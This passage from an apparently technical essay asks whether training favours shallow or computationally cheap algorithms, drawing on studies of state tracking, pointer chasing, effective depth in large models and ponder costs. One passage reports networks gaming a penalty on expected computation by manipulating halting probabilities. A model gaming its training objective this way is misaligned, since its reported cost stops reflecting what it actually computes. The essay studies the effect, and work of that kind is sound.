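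The bounds for solvable machines in general are much larger. The number of layers grows at most as |*Q*|² log |*Q*|, and the explicit formula gives 209 layers for five states. The bound on the width includes |*Q*| raised to a power on the order of 2^|*Q*|, plus a term proportional to *T*. For five states, this exceeds 10²³ neurons. These are worst-case bounds, and particular machines can need far fewer layers and neurons. Still, a constant-depth network is only guaranteed to be shallow relative to the length of a very long sequence, and it may not be small.

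If a widely believed conjecture about circuits is true, no fixed number of layers with polynomial width is enough for five cups at every length. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) finds that width would have to grow faster than polynomially to make up for the missing layers.

Liu and colleagues also found a two-layer shortcut for a walker on a line of cells with a wall at each end. Suppose the cells are numbered 0 to 3, and the walker starts at 0 and tries to move right, right, left, right, right, right, left. After each move, it is at cell 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 3 and 2. The wall blocks the sixth move, so the walker stays at 3.

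The shortcut first ignores the walls and computes running totals of 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 3. It then reads back from the end until it has found as many different totals as there are cells, in this case the four totals 3, 4, 2 and 1. The highest of these, 4, occurred more recently than the lowest, 1, so the walker was at the right-hand wall when the total was 4. The total has fallen by one since then, so the walker must be one cell to the left of that wall, at cell 2.

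### Same work, more work or less work

Parallel shortcuts fall into three kinds according to what they do to total computation.

Some parallel shortcuts, like the tree that adds eight numbers, do the same amount of computation as the step-by-step algorithm in fewer serial steps. The tree needs no extra computation because adding two partial sums takes no more work than adding one number to a running total.

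Other shortcuts, including all the scans in the table, reduce depth by doing more computation. Computer arithmetic has used such shortcuts for decades. When you add two binary numbers by hand, you work from right to left because each digit may carry a 1 into the next. The carry is the state of a two-state machine. Slides from the University of Washington's *CSE 311 Foundations of Computing I* (2011) show a tree of composed transitions that finds the last carry at a depth of 2 log₂ *n* with about *n* components. But addition requires every carry, so a parallel adder has to use a scan. For 64-digit binary numbers, Ladner and Fischer's adder has a depth of 14 and at most 896 gates. A standard right-to-left adder has only about 320 gates, but its depth is about 130.

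Other shortcuts reduce both serial depth and total computation by using a formula or heuristic to skip steps. In one task, Liu and colleagues had transformers report whether a string so far consists of complete repetitions of "abab". In one version, every input was the string "abababab…". A five-state machine can track this letter by letter, which takes 40 operations for the 40-letter strings in the experiment. Checking whether the position is a multiple of four gives the same answers in one operation. But the position check gives wrong answers once the string contains a mistake, which the five-state machine would detect.

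The walker shortcut can also save work without giving wrong answers. If only the final position matters, a program can read the moves backwards, keep a running total, and stop once the total has taken enough different values. For random moves on nine cells, this takes 36 moves on average, whether the walker has made a thousand moves or a million. In the worst case, the walker only steps back and forth between two cells, and the program has to read every move.

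The table sorts the constructions by the work that an ordinary program would do to find only the final state.

| Construction by Liu and colleagues | Layers | Work compared with the step-by-step algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Composing tables, for any machine | log₂ *T* | More, because each composition handles every possible state |
| Cascade of counters and memory units | Fixed for each machine | More, because several components process each symbol |
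| Counter | 1 | About the same |
| Memory unit | 1 | Less, because the search can stop at the last symbol written |
| Walker between two walls | 2 | Less on typical inputs |

When the task requires every state, all five constructions do more work in a transformer than the step-by-step algorithm, because attention repeats the sum or the search at each position. For the parity of 1,024 symbols, finding each count separately takes 523,776 additions, the same number as the separate trees for running totals. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) describes language models looking back in the same way, since they can often retrieve a state from earlier text instead of tracking it.

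### What the transformer itself spends

The step-by-step algorithm discussed so far is an ordinary program that does one lookup per symbol. A transformer would need more computation to run it in one forward pass, because it would need a layer for each swap, and every layer processes all 1,024 positions even though only one of them makes progress. That is 1,048,576 position updates, compared with 10,240 for a ten-layer transformer running the scan. At equal width, the shortcut therefore does about a hundredth of the computation.

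Attention adds computation to both networks, and the amount grows with the square of the sequence length whichever algorithm the network runs. Each head compares every position with itself and all earlier ones, which takes 524,800 comparisons per layer. The ten-layer network makes 5.2 million comparisons per head to support a scan with only 9,217 compositions. The 1,024-layer network makes 537 million comparisons per head.

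A transformer can also write each state as a token and read it back in. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) points out that a single layer is enough for this, because each new state depends only on the previous state and the next symbol. With swaps and states interleaved, the sequence has about 2,048 tokens, so one layer makes about 2.1 million comparisons per head. This is fewer than the scan's 5.2 million, but it takes about a thousand forward passes in a row.

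The scan does less total computation than the step-by-step algorithm if the transformer would run the steps through its layers, but more if it would write them out as text.

Counting layers also understates serial depth. An attention head adds up contributions from as many as 1,024 positions, which takes ten additions in a row even when they are arranged as a tree. If each step is an operation on two numbers, a "one-layer" parity counter therefore needs at least ten serial steps, and a ten-layer scan needs more than 100, still far fewer than the step-by-step algorithm's 1,024.

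### What transformers learned in 2022

The theorems show that the shortcuts exist, but not that training finds them. To test whether it does, Liu and colleagues trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on 19 semiautomata, including counters, nested brackets, walkers and rearrangements of several objects. The networks had 1 to 16 layers and a width of 512. They read random sequences of 100 symbols and had to output the semiautomaton's state at every position. Each training batch was new, and there were far too many possible sequences to memorize.

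On every task, at least one network got more than 99% of the states right on new sequences of the same kind. The number of layers needed varied widely:

- Nested brackets took one layer and the nine-cell walker took two.
- For parity, two layers reached 99.8%.
- The car on a four-place track took three layers.
- Tracking all 120 arrangements of five objects took 13 layers, and accuracy with eight layers was only 52%.

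These networks can't have been running the step-by-step algorithm at one symbol per layer, because 13 layers would process only 13 of the 100 symbols. They also can't have just memorized the effect of several symbols at a time. If ten layers handled ten symbols each, a network would need to distinguish about a billion sequences of the eight rearrangements used in the five-object task, far more than a width of 512 allows.

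The 99% results are the best of 20 training runs, and the median two-layer network got only 83% on parity. Accuracy is measured per position, so 99% means an average of one wrong state per 100 positions.

Liu and colleagues found attention heads in the walker networks that picked out the last visit to a wall, as their construction does, but they did not establish which shortcuts the networks had learned. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) give more direct evidence for scans in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*. They trained and fine-tuned language models to track rearrangements, and found that the models consistently learned one of two methods. One closely resembles the scan. The other first uses a formula that takes little computation to work out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half of the possible arrangements. It then chooses among the rest with a scan,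 which takes more computation.

The shortcuts were less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. In one test, Liu and colleagues trained networks to find the parity of 40-symbol sequences in which 0 and 1 were equally likely, then varied the proportion of 1s from 5% to 95%. Their accuracy fell sharply as the proportion moved away from one half, while an LSTM, a recurrent network that updates a state one symbol at a time, made no errors.

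The one-layer construction may explain this, because a network that counts the 1s and has learned which counts are odd can fail on counts it has rarely seen. When Liu and colleagues sorted the test sequences by the number of 1s, the transformer did worse on less familiar counts. The step-by-step algorithm has only two states, so it never reaches an unfamiliar one.

Longer sequences caused similar failures. Networks trained on sequences of 40 symbols did much worse on sequences of up to 128, for both parity and nested brackets. Randomly shifting the position numbers during training helped considerably but did not solve the problem.

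Transformers also needed more feedback than LSTMs. When training revealed the arrangement of five objects at only some positions, the transformer's accuracy dropped while the LSTM's did not. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) reports the same weakness in a more recent pretrained model, Qwen3-0.6B. The model was fine-tuned on records of 64 Python commands that rearranged five objects, and its tracking quickly got worse as the records showed the arrangement less often.

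Liu and colleagues got transformers to learn the step-by-step algorithm by giving them a scratchpad and biasing attention toward recent positions. In the scratchpad, each state appears after the symbol that led to it, so the network had to predict only one transition at a time. The scratchpad was not enough by itself, because a network can still use the shortcut without using the written states. With both changes, the transformer kept perfect accuracy on unfamiliar proportions of 1s and on longer sequences, but it lost the shortcut's low depth because it had to produce the states one after another.

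### Following a chain of pointers

Trained transformers have also learned shortcuts other than scans. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied a task called *k*-hop induction heads. In the string "baebcabebdea", the first hop from the final "a" goes back to the previous "a" and then to the letter after it, "b". The second hop goes from that "b" back to the previous "b" and then to the letter after it, "c". The task is to give the letter reached after *k* hops from each position in the string.

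Many hops can be computed in a few sequential steps, even though each hop seems to need the result of the one before. Every position first finds where one hop leads, then finds where two hops lead by looking up the pointer at its destination. The same procedure then gives four hops, eight and sixteen. Sanford and colleagues prove that a transformer with one head per layer and constant width can do *k* hops in ⌊log₂ *k*⌋ + 2 layers, where the brackets mean rounding down. For 16 hops this is six layers.

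Suppose the string has 100 letters and each position already has its one-hop pointer. Following 16 hops from the last position takes 16 lookups, one after another. Doubling takes four rounds of 100 lookups, or 400 in all, but its depth is 4. Most of the 400 are unnecessary, since the chain visits at most 16 positions, but the algorithm can't skip the others because the chain's path can't be determined in advance. The scan does extra work for the same reason when it computes what would happen to a ball under each of the five cups.

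If the task instead asks for an answer at every position, whether doubling saves work depends on which serial algorithm it replaces. Following each chain separately would take 1,600 lookups at a depth of 16, so doubling is shallower and uses fewer lookups. But a better serial program would do less total computation than doubling for large *k*, by going through the whole tree of pointers once and remembering the current path. Its work grows only with the length of the string, while the work of doubling also grows with log *k*.

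Sanford and colleagues trained transformers with two to six layers on strings of 100 letters and up to 16 hops. Four layers were enough for 4 hops, five for 8 and six for 16, as the formula predicts. The attention patterns closely matched the intermediate pointers in the doubling algorithm. This is more detailed evidence of the learned algorithm than Liu and colleagues had for most of their tasks.

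Sanford and colleagues also prove that several kinds of network that take less computation to run can't use the shortcut efficiently. A recurrent network needs either at least *k* layers or a width that grows in proportion to *N*/*k*⁶, where *N* is the length of the string. A one-layer transformer with chain of thought must write at least *k* tokens unless it is similarly wide.

The same trade-off applies to some variants of attention that avoid comparing every pair of positions. On long enough strings, these variants need either *k* layers or so much extra computation that the total becomes nearly quadratic again. These bounds have little bearing on the trained networks, because for 16 hops *k*⁶ is about 17 million and the strings had only 100 letters.

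## Does training a transformer favour less depth, less computation or neither?

Experiments so far show no general preference for either cost, and the way transformers run gives little reason to expect one. Davidovich and Ringel (2026), in *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*, give the cost of a forward pass as proportional to

*L* × *H* × *d* × *T*²,

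where *L* is the number of layers, *H* the number of attention heads, *d* the length of the list of numbers at each position and *T* the number of tokens. None of these depends on the values of the weights, so every algorithm that the network could learn costs the same to run.

Suppose two networks of the same shape give the same outputs, but one has its answer ready in layer 3 and the other needs all 12 layers. Both have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces, because the loss depends only on the final output. Gradient descent changes each weight to lower the loss, so it does not directly push the second network toward the first.

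Developers pay for computation, and *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* attributes the pressure for speed to their choices. In its example, a network runs several times before it acts. It uses all of a fixed number of runs, and the developers then decide whether to change that number for the next sample. With a limited budget, more runs per sample mean fewer samples to learn from. This pressure determines how much computation the network gets, but not which algorithm gradient descent finds within that limit.

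### Ceilings and preferences

The number of layers in a network limits its serial depth, and this limit is easy to mistake for a preference in training. Suppose one algorithm solves a task in 4 layers and another needs 12. Only the first fits in an 8-layer network, so finding it there isn't evidence of what training favours. If training still produced the 4-layer algorithm nearly every time in a network with 12 or more layers, where both fit, that would be evidence that it favours less depth.

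The shortcuts that Liu and colleagues found are evidence of a limit on depth, because networks of 1 to 16 layers can't process 100 symbols at one per layer. Varying the number of layers within that range shows how much depth each task needs, but not whether training would favour a shallower algorithm if a deeper one also fit.

Theorems about depth also usually concern the limits of what a network can represent. In *Why Depth Matters in Parallelizable Sequence Models*, Heo, Ngotiaoco and colleagues (2026) studied stacks of simple recurrent layers whose updates can be combined in parallel. They prove that log₂ *T* + 1 such layers can track any finite set of operations over *T* symbols, although the size of the state in their construction grows exponentially with *T*. Fewer layers leave an error that shrinks quickly as layers are added. On a short stretch of input, it scales as ε² for one layer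 and ε⁸ for three, where ε is below 1 and measures how much the state can change. If ε is 0.5, these factors are 0.25 and about 0.004. The results don't show which solutions training would favour.

### What could act as a price

Even without a direct penalty on computation, other features of training, such as competition between tasks for neurons and layers, could have a similar effect. A language model uses the same weights to predict grammar, facts and arithmetic, so an algorithm that occupies fewer neurons leaves more for other tasks. That algorithm can lower the overall loss even if it doesn't give better answers on its own task.

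Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, report a result consistent with this. They trained networks of 244 million parameters on maths problems, some to predict both the question and the answer and others to predict only the answer. The networks trained only on answers used more of their layers to predict them. Csordás and colleagues suggest this is probably because the other networks used capacity on the questions, which are hard to predict. The comparison rests on four examples, so it is only a hint. If the explanation is right, training penalizes the use of any kind of scarce capacity, and the penalty would disappear in a network with more capacity than it needs.

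In principle, weight decay could also act as a mild penalty on depth. This common training rule shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps reducing the loss. It penalizes large weights rather than operations, but the penalty may fall more heavily on late layers. In most current transformers, each layer adds its output to a running sum. At the start of training, these outputs are all about the same size. If they point in unrelated directions, the sum grows as the square root of the number of additions, so the 5th addition is half the size of the sum it joins, while the 101st is a tenth. A late layer therefore needs larger weights to make as much difference as an early one, and Csordás and colleagues point out that weight decay discourages this. An algorithm that finished in the early layers would not need those larger weights.

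Ease of learning could also explain an apparent preference for low depth or less computation, even if training penalizes neither. Gradient descent may find one algorithm sooner than another, and once the loss is near zero, there is little pressure on the network to change.

Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, show how gradient descent can produce a compact algorithm. They trained a recurrent network of 100 neurons to report the parity of sequences of up to ten symbols. At first it learned a separate internal state for each sequence, about 2,000 in all. Many of these states then merged, leaving a finite-state machine that also worked on sequences of up to 10,000 symbols. They argue that when two nearby states require the same future outputs, moving them together can be the quickest way to reduce the loss. Their mathematical model includes no weight decay,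 noise or penalty on computation. The merger made the learned algorithm much simpler, but its serial depth and total computation stayed the same because the network still made one update per symbol.

A method that takes more depth and computation can also be easier to learn. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, used more than 200,000 training runs to find the smallest training set with which a network could learn to add numbers and take the remainder. With up to 20 numbers and division by 5, a six-layer transformer needed about 1,700 examples if it wrote out the running totals after reading the input. It needed about 2 million if it had to give each total at the position of the matching number, without writing anything down first. Writing out the totals therefore took far less data, even though it takes more forward passes in a row and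 more computation. The training format determined the method in each case, so the experiment didn't test which one a transformer would learn if both were possible. But a difference this large could easily hide a preference for less depth or computation.

The same study found that transformers learned what amounted to a separate solution for each sequence length. Data from one length often didn't help with another, or even made it harder to learn. Recurrent networks instead reused a single update rule. The main advantage of the step-by-step algorithm is that one short rule covers every length, and a transformer that learns each length separately gets little benefit from this.

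### A bound on total computation

Davidovich and Ringel come closest to a theorem that training favours less total computation. They study which tasks a transformer can "capture", meaning that after training on a fixed number of examples of size up to *T*₀, it can stay accurate at any larger size *T* by training on a few more. The number of extra examples may grow only as log(*T*/*T*₀), so going from size 10 to size 1,000 allows twice as many as going from 10 to 100.

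A finite transformer performs on the order of *T*² operations in one forward pass, which limits what it can compute. Davidovich and Ringel remove this bound by studying transformers of infinite width, which can represent practically any function. In the simplest version of the infinite-width limit, the trained network's output is a weighted sum of similarities between the new input and the training examples. For a fixed number of examples and samples, estimating these similarities by random sampling takes on the order of *T*³ operations.

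This gives an algorithm for solving any task that the network has captured. So an infinitely wide transformer can't capture a task that needs substantially more than *T*³ operations, even if the algorithm is allowed to fail on a small fraction of inputs. If finite transformers approach the infinite limit as quickly as theory suggests for simpler networks, the bound falls to about *T*² and also covers networks that learn new internal features during training.

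Experiments with finite transformers agreed with the bound but did not test it very sharply:

- Transformers captured sorting and induction heads, which amount to a single hop in Sanford and colleagues' task. They also captured the search for a three-token string on average, though individual runs varied.
- They failed to capture context-free parsing, which recovers the nested structure of a string. The *T*² bound predicts this failure.
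- They also failed to capture shortest paths and minimum cuts in graphs. The bound permits both, and networks with 40 layers failed too.

The last two failures must have some other cause. More importantly for speed priors, the bound compares tasks, not different algorithms for the same task. The step-by-step algorithm for tracking a ball under cups takes a number of operations proportional to *T*, and the simple scan takes a number proportional to *T* log *T*. Both are far below *T*², so the theorem doesn't predict which of them a transformer would learn. It also treats the number of layers as a constant, so it can't show whether training favours less depth.

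### Networks with layers to spare

Better evidence comes from networks in which more than one algorithm fits. One example is the language models in which Li and colleagues found scans. Most of these models had 12 layers and had to track 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. The step-by-step algorithm therefore needed more layers than the models had, but a scan needs only about seven.

A shallower method also works for three objects. Their six arrangements behave like the car on a circular track, but with three places instead of four, so the same shortcut of counting reversals and then moves tracks them in a fixed number of layers. Liu and colleagues' networks needed only three layers for the four-place track.

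Li and colleagues tested which method their models used by training simple classifiers to read the current arrangement from each layer. The arrangement should become readable at every position within the first few layers under the fixed-depth method, while under a scan the number of positions where it is readable should double with each layer. They saw roughly this doubling for both three and five objects, and found no evidence of the fixed-depth method. Training therefore produced a scan even though the models could, at least in theory, have implemented a shallower algorithm.

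This counts against a strong preference for low depth, but it might seem to support a preference for less total computation. For 100 positions, the simple scan combines 573 pairs of tables, which takes 1,719 lookups for three objects. The fixed-depth method needs two counts at every position, which takes about 9,900 additions if attention computes each count separately. By this measure, the method the models learned is deeper but uses less total computation.

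However, ease of learning could explain the same result, because the fixed-depth method also has to find remainders of large counts. Some models did learn half of that method, finding the parity of the swaps before scanning. GPT-2 models split about evenly between this hybrid and the plain scan. Pythia models mostly learned the plain scan if they had already trained on ordinary text, and the hybrid if they had not. Model size made little difference, and preliminary training on parity reliably led to the hybrid. The models' starting weights and earlier training seem to have mattered more than the depth or computation either method required.

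In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) tested the choice more directly. They trained two-layer transformers to sort 16 different numbers, a task that needs only one attention layer. When they removed the second attention layer after training, some networks sorted as well as before, while the rest failed almost completely.

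When both layers started with weights of the same typical size, 26% of 100 networks needed both attention layers and the rest needed only the first. This looks like a moderate preference for less depth, but small changes to the starting weights overturned it:

| Typical size of first layer's starting weights | Typical size of second layer's starting weights | Networks that needed both attention layers |
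|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.010 | 26% |
| 0.010 | 0.013 | 100% |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0% |

Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that a layer with larger starting weights gets larger gradients and so develops first. If the first layer solves the task early enough, training never pushes the second attention layer to do anything useful. A fixed penalty on depth would not disappear when the second layer's weights started 30% larger.

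Four-layer networks were even less economical. When all four layers started at the same scale, none of 50 networks could sort using only the first attention layer. That number rose to 14 of 50 when the last three layers started at half the scale of the first.

Width also affected how much depth the networks used. With numbers drawn from 1 to 256, every network needed both attention layers when each position held 32 values, but none did when it held 80. Harder tasks increased the use of depth, with networks mostly using one attention layer when the numbers went up to 64 and both when they went up to 512. Training seems to use extra depth when width is scarce, which fits the idea of competition for capacity.

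Spare width did not go unused either. Gatmiry and colleagues trained 20 one-layer networks with two attention heads, either of which was large enough to do the job. Removing one head made all 20 lose most of their accuracy. A preference for less total computation should have left the second head idle at least some of the time. (Removable heads did become more common in networks with four or eight per layer.)

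The sorting experiment can't show whether training favours less depth or less computation, because using one attention layer instead of two reduces both. The reduction may also be less than a full layer, since a network that ignores its second attention layer may still use the feedforward part that follows it. The two solutions perform equally well only on typical inputs of the training length. Only networks that used both attention layers could sort much longer lists. When the task was to find the smallest number, networks that used one attention layer did better on long lists.

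Networks may also spread an algorithm over more layers than it needs. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) describes transformers of several depths trained on the same synthetic data, for which the ideal prediction takes a known number of steps. Networks below a minimum depth predicted less well. Deeper networks stretched the same computation over all of their layers. If training favoured low depth, they would have finished early and left the remaining layers unused.

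### How much depth do large language models use?

Csordás and colleagues found the same stretching in large language models. They trained linear maps to predict the internal values of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the shallower Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth, such as the middle of each model. The deeper model seems to perform much the same computation in smaller steps.

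Their other experiments might suggest that models limit the depth they use. In Llama 3.1 70B, they skipped one layer at a time while the model processed maths problems. Except for a few layers near the top, skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what the model computed at later tokens. Most of the second half appeared to refine the prediction for the current token. They also calculated the average depth of the layers that influenced later predictions, using 20 examples at each level of difficulty. This average did not increase for harder maths problems or for questions that required more steps of reasoning.

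*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) extended this to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models used more layers, but about the same proportion of their total. Models trained to write long chains of thought used no more of their depth than the models they were based on. Hu and colleagues conclude that better reasoning came from writing more text, not from deeper computation per token.

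A preference for low depth is a poor explanation for why the proportion of unused layers stays fixed as models get deeper. If training penalized each layer used, deeper models should leave a larger share of their layers unused. Csordás and colleagues' point about late layers and weight decay explains the fixed proportion at least as well.

The number of layers in use also overstates serial depth, because neighbouring layers don't always depend on each other. *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs* (2025) reports running layers 17 to 27 of a 32-layer model in parallel instead of in order. This reduced the depth to 23 and raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 3.1 points. Evidently, training had not made every layer need the previous layer's output.

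Other studies find that models do use more depth when a task calls for it. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) found that models answering questions about chains of relationships used more layers to combine information as the chains got longer. The effect was strongest in models fine-tuned on the task without having to preserve their general language ability. Csordás and colleagues also saw this effect in small networks they trained from scratch on maths, but not in most examples from a Llama model they fine-tuned. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that how much depth matters depends on what one measures. When layers were removed, early ones mattered most for predicting text and retrieving facts, while middle and late ones were essential for reasoning and generating text.

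These studies disagree about how well models use their depth. On either view, how models use depth seems to depend on what lowers the loss, and none of the studies tests whether training favours a shallow algorithm or a deep one when both are equally good.

### Double descent and the shape of a network

The dispute over double descent in *Musings on the Speed Prior* is about what counts as speed. Hubinger measured it by network size, but a commenter objected that the experiments vary only width.

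*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) gives the number of parameters in a transformer as about 12*m*²ℓ, where *m* is the width and ℓ the number of layers. A network with a width of 512 and 8 layers has about 25 million parameters. Doubling the width to 1,024 or increasing the layers to 32 raises this to about 101 million. Either change roughly quadruples the computation per token, leaving aside attention's comparisons between positions, but only the second increases serial depth. Experiments that vary width therefore provide evidence about a prior that penalizes total computation, but almost none about one that penalizes serial depth.

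Even for total computation, the evidence is indirect. Double descent describes what happens when a developer picks the smallest network that fits the data. A speed prior could instead favour an algorithm that uses little computation inside a large network, and the network would keep all its spare parameters. The usual experiments don't test this case. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* acknowledges that too strong a speed prior could hurt performance, but predicts that a moderate one would do little harm and would free up time for more training samples.

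Hubinger's defence of priors that count depth relies on another finding, that networks with very different ratios of width to depth perform about equally well. Newer work suggests that this is true only within limits. *Neural Scaling Universality* treats the part of the loss that depends on shape as

*c*ₘ/*m* + *c*ℓ/ℓ,

where the two constants come from measurements. For a fixed number of parameters, this has a minimum where width contributes twice as much to the loss as depth does. The formula implies that halving the depth from there, and using the parameters for extra width, raises this part of the loss by 14%. Doubling the depth raises it by 11%, while cutting it to a quarter raises it by 67%. A moderate penalty on depth would thus cost little performance, but a severe one would cost a lot. The predicted best ratio is close to those of the GPT-3, Pythia and Chinchilla models.

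Fahim and Karim (2026) make a stronger case for wide networks in *The Depth Delusion*. They trained 30 transformers with 17 million to 7 billion parameters and estimated that the best depth grows as computation to the power 0.12 and the best width as computation to the power 0.34. With a thousand times more computation, the best network would be about 10 times as wide but only 2.3 times as deep. At the largest scale, a 64-layer model had a loss 0.12 nats higher than a 32-layer model of similar size (a nat is about 1.44 bits). This conflicts with *Neural Scaling Universality*, whose formula implies that width and depth should grow in proportion.

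Part of the disadvantage of deep networks may come from how developers train them. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) cites research showing that a method called CompleteP, which adjusts a network's parameters and optimizer to its depth, can change how efficient deep models are.

The best depth also depends on whether the network has another way to compute in sequence, such as carrying its internal state from one step to the next. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) held the computation per step roughly constant and varied how much of it ran in sequence rather than in parallel. One task was Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which one bad move can leave the player stuck. At the smallest budget, networks with this kind of memory did best with four layers, while those without it did best with eight and got much worse results. At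 the largest budget, the networks without memory were still improving at 16 layers. Language models trained on about a billion tokens showed a similar pattern, and across the two tasks networks with memory did best with two to four layers.

All of these studies compare networks that a developer might build. They help estimate how much a limit on depth would reduce performance, but they don't show which algorithm gradient descent would select when both a shallow and a deep one are available.

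### An experiment that could decide

*Sequential Group Composition* (2026) treats a closely related question as open, namely when training leads transformers to algebraic shortcuts instead of sequential or parallel composition. To settle whether training favours less serial depth or less total computation, researchers would need a task where the solution with less depth uses more computation. The network would need enough layers for both solutions, and both would have to be equally easy to learn.

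Tracking a ball under five cups ranks the solutions in opposite orders, and with short sequences a network of 40 layers has room for either:

| Swaps | Depth, step by step | Depth, simple scan | Lookups, step by step | Lookups, simple scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 3 | 8 | 85 |
| 16 | 16 | 4 | 16 | 245 |
| 32 | 32 | 5 | 32 | 645 |

The network always performs all its operations, so "total computation" here has to mean those the answer depends on. Researchers could measure this by replacing the values at one position in one layer with an average and checking whether the answer changes. For 16 swaps, the step-by-step algorithm should need new work at about 16 combinations of position and layer, and the scan at about 49. Li and colleagues' classifiers would provide a second test, because the number of states they can read should rise by one per layer for the step-by-step algorithm and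 double with each layer for the scan.

Learning difficulty is the hardest thing to match. In the step-by-step algorithm, 16 layers must each learn the same lookup, while in the scan only four layers must learn how to combine tables. An ordinary transformer might therefore learn the scan because fewer layers need training. Sharing weights across layers would avoid this repetition, but each layer would then need its layer number as an input so that the scan could double the distance it looks back. Researchers could also train some networks with feedback on one algorithm's intermediate results and others with feedback on the other's, then adjust the task until both algorithms needed the same amount of data, as measured by Ebrahimi and colleagues' smallest sufficient training set.

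The main runs would give feedback only on the ball's position after the last swap, since feedback on every position would teach the network the step-by-step algorithm's intermediate results. They would need many random starts and several scales of starting weights in each layer, because Gatmiry and colleagues changed their result so easily. If training favours low depth, most networks should learn the scan at every scale, and the share that do should grow as the sequences get longer. If it favours less total computation, most should learn the step-by-step algorithm. If it favours neither, the algorithm a network learns should depend on its starting weights, as it did for sorting. Repeating the runs without weight decay, and again with a second task that competes for the same neurons, would show whether weight decay or that competition causes any preference that appears.

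## What happens when training charges for one of the costs?

Ordinary training does not directly penalize computation, but some methods add a penalty to the loss or the reward. Most of these penalties apply to steps of a fixed size, such as one pass through a network, so a model that takes fewer steps reduces both its serial depth and its total computation. One can change without the other when several agents work in parallel, or when a network runs only part of each layer.

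### The ponder cost

A recurrent network normally makes one update per input. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) lets the network determine how many updates to make. After each update, an extra output called the halting unit gives a number between 0 and 1, and the network moves on to the next input once these numbers add up to at least 0.99. If the numbers are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, it stops after three updates. Its answer averages the three intermediate answers, with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and the remaining 0.2.

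With no limit on updates, the network tends to go on for as long as it can, because this postpones its errors. Graves therefore added a "ponder cost" to the loss:

loss = prediction error + τ × Σ over *t* of (*N*(*t*) + *R*(*t*)).

Here *N*(*t*) is the number of updates for input *t*, *R*(*t*) is the remaining weight on the last one, and τ sets how strongly training penalizes the ponder cost. In the example, the ponder cost is 3 + 0.2 = 3.2. Because *N* changes only in whole steps, gradient descent can't reduce it directly and reduces *R* instead. It does this by raising the earlier halting numbers, and eventually the network stops one update sooner.

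Each update depends on the result of the previous one, so the ponder cost measures serial depth. It also measures total computation, because each update runs the whole network once.

The networks used their extra updates where they helped:

- When they had to find the parity of 64 numbers presented all at once, the average error was almost 40% without extra updates and below 5% with a τ of 0.03 or less.
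- In addition, the networks with the highest penalties made about one more update for each extra digit, as an efficient method of long addition would.
- In sorting, the error fell from about 12% to 6%, but the best networks did roughly nine times as much computation.
- In predicting Wikipedia text one character at a time, they made few extra updates and gained little. They paused at spaces, and for longer at commas and full stops.

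Graves speculates that a higher penalty on updates led the parity networks to process larger chunks of the input in each update and then combine the results. This would reduce the number of updates by doing more in parallel. The ponder cost doesn't penalize the extra parallel work, because each update adds the same amount to it however much of the network's width the algorithm uses.

In the example of the ball under five cups, a network that repeats one wide block of layers would need 1,024 repetitions to follow the ball through 1,024 swaps, but only 10 to run the simple scan. The ponder cost strongly favours the scan, even though it needs 45 times as many lookups, because each repetition adds the same amount to the ponder cost however many lookups it does. So the ponder cost selects for algorithms with low serial depth, even if they need more operations, although it rises with both serial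 depth and total computation on the hardware.

Graves also found that networks could exploit a slightly different penalty on the expected number of updates, which treated the halting numbers as probabilities. Networks learned to set the first halting number just below the threshold and the following ones to zero, which kept the expected number of updates low while the network continued running. The final answer got very little weight in the average, but the network made its values so large that they dominated anyway.

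### PonderNet and looped language models

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, replaced the ponder cost with a prior over stopping times. At each step, the network gives a probability of stopping now if it has not stopped already. If this is always 0.5, the chances of stopping at the first three steps are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The loss is

Σ over *n* of *p*ₙ × (error at step *n*) + β × KL(*p* ‖ prior),

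where *p*ₙ is the probability of stopping at step *n*, and KL measures how far these probabilities are from the prior. The prior is geometric, so each further step is less likely than the last by a constant factor, 1 − λ. Its average is 1/λ steps.

Banino and colleagues write that they do not directly minimize the number of steps, but the geometric prior implies a price per step. A network that always stops at step *n* has a KL of

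ln(1/λ) + (*n* − 1) × ln(1/(1 − λ)),

leaving aside a constant that comes from capping the number of steps. With λ = 0.1, each extra step costs about 0.105 nats, so always stopping at step 10 costs 0.74 nats more than always stopping at step 3. This price is linear in time, so going from 1,000 steps to 2,000 costs a thousand times as much as going from 1 to 2. Under Levin complexity, the two cost the same.

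In the PonderNet experiments β was only 0.01, so the penalty was small. On parity, a network whose prior averaged 10 steps settled at about 3. The KL term is smallest when the network matches its prior, so the drop must have come from the prediction error, which is averaged over stopping times and is therefore lower when the network has the right answer early. On harder parity problems than those in training, the network increased its steps to about 5 and was almost always right. It failed to learn parity only when the prior averaged about one step. On a set of 20 question-answering tasks, a transformer with PonderNet took 1,658 steps, compared with 10,161 for a similar one that used Graves's method.

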